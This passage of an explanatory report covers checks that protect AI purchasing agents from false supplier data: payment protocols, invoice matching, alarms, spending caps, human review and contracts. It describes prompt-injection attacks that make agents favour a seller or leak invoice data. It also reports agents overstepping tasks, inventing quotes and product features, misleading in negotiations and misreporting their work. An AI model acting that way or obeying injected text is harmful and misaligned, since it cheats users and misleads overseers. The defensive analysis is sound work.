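Only a person should be able to record the result of the call. Otherwise, text in the supplier's email may cause the language model to record a call that never took place.

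### What the agent payment protocols prove

These checks suit suppliers that a business pays repeatedly. For shopping on unfamiliar sites, payment companies and AI developers have designed protocols that let an agent and a shop exchange signatures during the purchase.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, has since taken over its standardisation. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has both the buyer's side and the seller sign. If the café's owner wants the agent to buy cups unattended, the purchase works like this:

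1. The owner approves conditions, such as a maximum price and the permitted sellers, on a screen that no language model controls. A signed record called an open mandate ties these conditions to the agent's own key.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the shop signs the checkout, which lists the items and the total.
3. The agent signs one closed mandate for that checkout and another for its payment. Each is tied to the signed checkout by a hash, so nobody can use it for a different order.
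4. The shop checks the order against the owner's conditions. The company that holds the payment details checks the payment against them before releasing anything to the shop.

AP2 therefore gives the seller proof of the buyer's authority and gives the buyer proof of the seller's offer. Both can keep the signed records as evidence in a dispute. The process is simpler when the owner is present, because the owner approves the finished checkout directly.

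The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common set of rules for shops and agents, explains how the buyer's side checks the shop's signature. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires this check before the buyer's software shows the checkout to the user. Once both sides agree to use AP2, neither may go back to an unsigned checkout, so an attacker can't avoid the check by leaving out the signature.

The buyer's software gets the shop's public key from the shop's own website. A valid signature therefore proves that the offer came from that site, but not that the site belongs to the brand it resembles. A fake shop could publish its own key and sign its offers correctly, and it would have no reason to enforce the buyer's conditions. The company holding the payment details could still refuse to pay if the buyer had limited the purchase to named sellers.

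A signature also comes too late to protect the agent's choice of product. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and an earlier version of AP2, then asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. With honest product descriptions, the agent ranked suitable shoes first. When a seller's description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that seller's shoes first in all 10 trials, even though every signature remained valid. In six of those trials, the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted.

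Ten trials with one model and one request are a small sample, but ten successes would be unlikely if the true success rate were much below 75 percent. AP2 has since changed its mandates but still leaves the choice of product to the agent. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible, treats every language model as a potential attacker, and relies on the owner's conditions to limit the damage.

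Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, is designed to help shops tell whether a visiting program is a real customer's agent or an unwanted bot. The agent signs each request, and the shop or its web host checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that each signature includes the time and a session number, and works only for one shop, one page and one kind of action, either browsing or paying. A thief who copies the request therefore can't reuse it elsewhere.

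Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* calls checking the agent's signature the merchant's primary task, and describes no matching signature from the merchant. As Visa presents it, the protocol proves who the buyer is but doesn't authenticate the seller's offer. Shops could use it against some attacks on their own software, for instance by holding stock in carts only for recognised agents. It doesn't protect the buyer from a fake shop, which can take the order without checking the signature. Visa's design also lets an agent pass on a customer's email address or phone number if the customer agrees, so a fake shop might collect those too.

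### Four attacks against the main checks

The table shows how the checks would work for the café chain, assuming it has the supplier's domain, public key and phone number on file from earlier dealings.

| Attack | Signature on the email or file | E-invoicing network | Company register | Call to the number on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger forges an invoice from the supplier | Stops it | Usually stops it | Misses it | Stops it |
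| The real supplier reports false stock | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The supplier's signed file contains hidden text | Misses it | Helps if software reads only the fixed fields | Misses it | Helps only if the text changes the bank details |
| A criminal sends new bank details from the supplier's hijacked mailbox | Misses it, unless the signing key is kept elsewhere | Stops it if the café accepts new details only through the network | Misses it | Stops it |

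A stranger who forges a supplier's invoice can't sign it as the supplier, because only the supplier has the private key. To send it through the Peppol invoicing network, the stranger would have to convince a service provider that they were the supplier. Checking the company register wouldn't expose the forgery, since the company named on the invoice exists, but phoning the supplier would reveal that it never sent the invoice.

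A supplier's false stock report passes every check on who sent it, because the supplier did send it. If the buyer phones to confirm, the person who answers may repeat the false figure. A signature is still somewhat useful, since it makes it hard for the supplier to deny later that it sent the report.

A signed invoice can still contain hidden text, because the signature covers the whole file, including the parts a person can't see. The supplier may have added the text, or an intruder may have put it in the supplier's invoice template. Removing it changes the file and makes the signature invalid, so the café's software should check the signature on the original before giving the model a cleaned copy. Peppol invoices can include free-text notes and attachments, and text in these can still manipulate a model that reads them.

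The criminal who hijacked the mailbox logged in with the supplier's real password, so the mail server signs the message as usual. Replying by email to ask whether the change is genuine would be useless, because the criminal would answer. Phoning the supplier works only if the number on file is still the supplier's. A criminal might send a new phone number in March and new bank details in April, so the café needs to confirm any change of phone number by calling the old one.

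## Checking whether the data are true, and limiting the loss

Suppose the café chain's software receives a stock report with the cup supplier's valid signature. The report lists 200 cartons, but the warehouse holds 5,000. The chain can check the figure against other evidence, limit how much its software can spend without human review, or agree a contract under which the supplier loses money by lying.

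### Matching orders, deliveries and invoices

Many accounts departments use three-way matching, in which software compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice, and pays only if all three agree. This would catch the supplier that delivers 10 cartons and bills for 12, because only $500 of the $600 invoice is for cartons recorded as arriving. The software then holds the invoice until someone resolves the difference.

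This works only if the chain makes its own delivery record. Suppliers usually enclose a delivery note, and a busy clerk may copy its figure of 12 without counting. The software then compares two of the supplier's own figures. The chain can prevent this by having the clerk enter a count before the screen shows the expected number, which takes a few extra minutes per delivery.

Companies often let small differences through, because rounding and freight charges would otherwise hold up honest invoices. A supplier that learns of a 2 percent tolerance can add $12 to each monthly invoice, or $144 a year. Software can catch this by adding up each supplier's differences over the year, since honest mistakes should go in both directions.

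Three-way matching doesn't catch the false stock report. The chain orders cups before it needs them, but the cups arrive and the invoice is correct, so all three documents match.

### Comparing several sources

To check the stock report, the chain needs evidence that doesn't come from the supplier. It could ask a second distributor whether cups are scarce. Its own records may be enough to check delivery times. If the supplier quotes ten days but each of the last 20 orders took five, the software can ask for an explanation before it raises the reorder point.

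For prices, the software can collect several figures and take the median, the middle figure when they are sorted. The table shows five sources for the price of a carton.

| Sources | Prices reported | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | $49, $50, $50, $51, $52 | $50.40 | $50 |
| Two report $80 | $50, $51, $52, $80, $80 | $62.60 | $52 |
| Three report $80 | $51, $52, $80, $80, $80 | $68.60 | $80 |

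With five sources, two false figures can't push the median outside the range of the honest ones. In general, the median of 2*k* + 1 figures stays within that range when up to *k* are false. The attacker can still move it within that range, here from $50 to $52, so a median protects better when honest sources agree closely.

The sources also have to be independent. If three of the five websites copy their prices from one wholesaler, a single false entry can produce the result in the last row of the table. The owner can check for copying by looking for sources that change at the same moment or repeat the same mistakes. An attacker with enough money can still manipulate all the sources even if they are independent, as Eisenberg did when he bought a thinly traded token on several exchanges.

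A median is also slow to reflect true news. If a factory fire raises the price to $80, the first two sources to report it move the median no more than two false reports would, and the chain may miss its last chance to buy at $50.

### Alarms for sudden changes

An alarm compares each new figure with earlier ones. Suppose a carton's price averages $50, with a standard deviation of $1. A common rule flags any price more than three standard deviations from the average, so here it flags prices below $47 or above $53.

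Slow changes can get past an alarm like this if the average follows the recent data. A supplier that raises its price by 1 percent a month adds about 50 cents each time, and after a year the carton costs $56.34. Naveiro's attacker used the same weakness by gradually lowering sales figures. If the software instead compares each price with the original $50, the alarm sounds in the sixth month, at $53.08.

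A running total of small differences catches a persistent overcharge sooner. After each delivery, the software calculates

*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − *m* − *k*)

where *x* is the new price, *m* is the normal price and *k* is a small allowance for chance. With *m* = $50 and *k* = 50 cents, the alarm sounds when *S* passes $5. The software keeps a second total for prices that are too low.

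If the supplier permanently adds $1 to its price and the usual variation continues, the running total takes about 10 deliveries on average to detect the increase, and the three-standard-deviation rule takes about 44. For a chain that buys monthly, that is about ten months instead of nearly four years. The running total also produces slightly fewer false alarms, but it reacts more slowly to a single very large jump.

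A company that watches many products will get many false alarms. If prices follow a normal distribution, the three-standard-deviation rule flags 0.27 percent of honest ones. With 200 products checked daily, that makes about 197 false alarms a year, which cost almost $2,000 if each takes $10 of staff time. If suppliers attempt two manipulations a year, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine, and the staff may stop taking alarms seriously. Real prices jump more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the number of false alarms would probably be higher.

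The owner has to decide what happens while someone investigates. If the software stops ordering, the café may run out of cups during a real shortage. A competitor could also set off the alarm on purpose to keep the chain from buying.

### Limits on what the agent can spend

A limit on spending works even when nobody detects the lie. If the agent has a cap on each order, then

largest loss = cap per order × number of orders before an audit

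Suppose each order is capped at $1,000, the agent can place three orders a day, and a person reviews its purchases every 30 days. The agent can lose at most $90,000 between reviews. Capping total spending at $1,000 a day reduces this to $30,000, and also reviewing purchases weekly reduces it to $7,000. If a review takes $25 of staff time, weekly reviews cost $1,000 a year more than monthly ones.

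This is an upper bound, because the chain can usually use or resell some of what it bought. The formula counts only purchases, so an agent that can also grant discounts or sign a lease needs separate limits on those. The agent running Anthropic's vending machine, for example, gave away its stock.

| Limit | What it stops | What gets past it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per day | A burst of bad orders | A slightly high price on every order | Bulk discounts and urgent purchases above the cap |
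| List of approved suppliers | Fake shops and unknown sellers | False claims by a supplier on the list | Cheaper offers from newcomers |
| Three-day delay before paying a new account | Fraud that someone notices within three days | A false account that nobody checks | Deals that require immediate payment |

The supplier list may be the most expensive of these limits. If a new seller offers cups that match their description at $46 a carton instead of $50, excluding that seller costs the chain $576 a year. The chain could instead let the agent place one small trial order with each new seller.

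As with payments, ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a supplier might manipulate a language model into exceeding a cap written in its instructions.

### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Owners often require a person to approve orders above a certain amount. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such approval works by asking 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

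In one scenario, the user wanted to send an auditor only the totals from supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note led the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asked for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient was correct and the filename looked normal, so the reviewer had no reason to refuse based on the request alone.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
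|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers caught more unsafe requests when they had more information, but even with the best display they let through almost a quarter of them. That display's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. An employee who sees one bad order in a thousand would probably be less alert than these volunteers, who saw unsafe requests half the time.

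Automatic blocking did better in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues used the monitor behind the last display to stop any action that broke the user's rules or that the monitor could not fully trace. For one agent, the share of unsafe actions carried out fell from 43 to 5 percent. However, the monitor needs clear rules and could not assess whether a supplier's price was fair.

People also approve spending that they never asked for. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject each action individually approved 40 percent of these seven, and 32 percent of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of these approvals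 were reasonable. For example, 88 percent allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

Another group first set standing rules for spending and three other kinds of action, and blocked even less. Of 35 participants, 31 chose to have the agent ask before spending money, and those who received the request for the lounge pass approved it 61 percent of the time. This rule only postponed the decision until the agent asked, whereas a numerical spending cap, which Yan did not test, would have settled it in advance.

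A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account can miss errors in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's log listed all three items that one participant's food order was supposed to include, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who had used the old display.

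People review approval requests less carefully when the requests are frequent. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and in 80 of them the agent's actions had been approved automatically. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to block forbidden actions, allow low-risk ones automatically and send only the rest to a person. An action's risk depends as much on whether it can be undone as on its size.

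An owner can estimate where to set the threshold. If *c* is the cost of a review, *p* the chance that an order is bad and *s* the share of bad orders that reviewers stop, a review pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds

*c* / (*p* × *s*)

With the best display in Hossain's study, a review took about 33 seconds, which costs 33 cents if the reviewer's time costs a cent per second. Reviewers also refused 14 percent of harmless requests. If each refusal causes a delay that costs $5, that adds an average of 71 cents per review, for a total of $1.04. If one order in 1,000 is bad and reviewers stop 76 percent of those, a review saves more than it costs when a bad order would lose more than about $1,370. A $600 cup order can therefore go through without review, but a change of bank details that puts $7,200 at risk should be reviewed.

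A seller that knows the threshold for review can ask for three orders of $600 instead of one of $1,800, so the software should add up each supplier's recent orders. The reviewer also needs the power to stop a purchase. TechRepublic points out that in the simulation where Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes, every email to management got an automated reply and nobody intervened.

### Contracts that make lying expensive

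A supplier or customer that profits from lying will keep trying, so a contract that removes the profit can protect the agent better than another check. Lying about forecasts is the best-studied case. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2001) studies contracts that let a supplier trust a manufacturer's forecast even though the manufacturer has a reason to inflate it.

A laboratory game designed by Özalp Özer, Yanchong Zheng and Kay-Yut Chen shows the conflict in numbers. A supplier pays $60 to prepare each unit of capacity and sells finished units for $75 to a manufacturer, which resells them for $100. The manufacturer's demand forecast can be off by up to 75 units in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The manufacturer reports a number to the supplier, which then chooses its capacity before anyone knows the demand.

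The supplier earns $15 on each unit it sells and loses $60 on each unit of capacity that goes unused. By the newsvendor rule, it should therefore set capacity 45 units below the forecast, a level that demand falls below one time in five. The manufacturer loses nothing on unused capacity and would like the supplier to have much more capacity.

A contract can change this by requiring the manufacturer to buy part of what it forecasts. The table gives average profits when the true forecast is 250 and the supplier believes the report. In the last column, the manufacturer must pay for at least 80 percent of the quantity it reported, and any surplus is worthless.

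| Forecast reported | Capacity prepared | Supplier's profit, no commitment | Manufacturer's profit, no commitment | Manufacturer's profit with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (true) | 205 | $2,850 | $5,050 | $4,894 |
| 270 | 225 | $2,750 | $5,417 | $4,996 |
| 300 | 255 | $2,225 | $5,842 | $4,785 |
| 370 | 325 | −$750 | $6,250 | $2,590 |

Without a commitment, the manufacturer gains by exaggerating all the way to 370, but a commitment reduces its best exaggeration to about 20 units. The commitment costs an honest manufacturer $156 on average, because it sometimes has to pay for units it can't sell.

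The supplier may also break the deal. *Contracting to Assure Supply* therefore distinguishes contracts that require the supplier to build a certain capacity from those that leave it free to build less. If the manufacturer can't enforce the promised capacity, the price has to give the supplier a reason to build it.

Agents are slow to negotiate such contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over quantity and payment, in which only the buyer knew the demand. The models reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. The delay reduced the possible gains by 21 to 34 percent, depending on how much the parties valued speed.

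When the supplier provides the forecast, the contract can require it to take back unsold stock. In the cake example, a supplier that inflated its forecast by 15 percent sold 15 more boxes a weekend. If each box costs $3 to make and sells to the chain for $4, the supplier earns an extra $15. If it must refund the full $4 for each leftover box, which it can resell for $2, about 13 of the 15 extra boxes come back, and the supplier loses roughly $10 by inflating the forecast.

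But a full refund also removes the chain's reason to order carefully, because leftovers no longer cost it anything. A refund of $3 would split the risk between the two companies. Lariviere (2002), in *Inducing Forecast Revelation through Restricted Returns*, studied a related conflict, in which generous returns can raise a supplier's profit but restricting them seems a natural way to make the retailer invest in a good forecast.

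To guard against phantom orders, a supplier can use a rule known as turn-and-earn, which divides scarce cups in proportion to each customer's past purchases instead of its current order. In the earlier example, ten customers needed 1,000 cartons each and the supplier had 8,000. If each bought 1,000 last year, each gets 800 whatever it orders now. To raise its share to 976, a customer would have had to spend $12,500 on 250 extra cartons last year, although it could have used or resold them. The rule leaves a fast-growing café short and gives a shrinking one more than it needs.

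### Whether people and agents report honestly

In Özer's game without a commitment, people behaved more honestly than standard theory predicts. Under that theory, reports are worthless and suppliers ignore them, but in the original experiment, published in 2011, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers responded with more capacity.

*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) repeated the game with 90 participants at Michigan and Cornell and confirmed both results. Partners changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation. At Michigan, the fitted results imply that a manufacturer with a forecast of 250 reported about 276, and that the supplier then prepared about 212 units. That is close to the 205 the supplier would have chosen had it known the true forecast, because its caution roughly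 cancelled the manufacturer's exaggeration.

Older language models also sent informative reports. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had 11 models play both roles with instructions to maximise profit. For each extra unit in the true forecast, the reports rose by between 0.27 and 0.99 units. This measures how closely the reports followed the forecasts, but not how honest they were, because a manufacturer that added 50 to every forecast would still score a perfect 1. None of the models used extended reasoning, and a stronger model might work out that exaggerating would raise its profit.

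Newer models mislead when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in grocery trades where only one side knew the other's price limit. A model judge rated the informed side's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true statements. All five scored between 1.0 and 1.3. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

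Despite their deception, informed sellers kept only 28 to 42 percent of the gain from trade, while the uninformed buyers got most of the rest. But models trained to earn more struck better deals and became less honest. A company that tunes its sales agent for profit may get the same result, so its customers can take little reassurance from the experiments on models without this training.

Penalties can change how agents behave. In a simulated marketplace described by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, seller agents under competitive pressure invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings, even with instructions to be honest. The marketplace could not check the claims, so it lowered a seller's rating according to buyers' complaints:

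penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The threshold *τ*, about 7.5 percent, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With *λ* at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues made the penalty larger for trusted sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely.

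The sellers invented far fewer features once lying reduced their sales, but they also needed a reminder after each fall in their rating to reconsider what might have caused it. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but it can't make a seller's owner add the reminder. A seller can also exaggerate without penalty as long as no more than 7.5 percent of its buyers complain.
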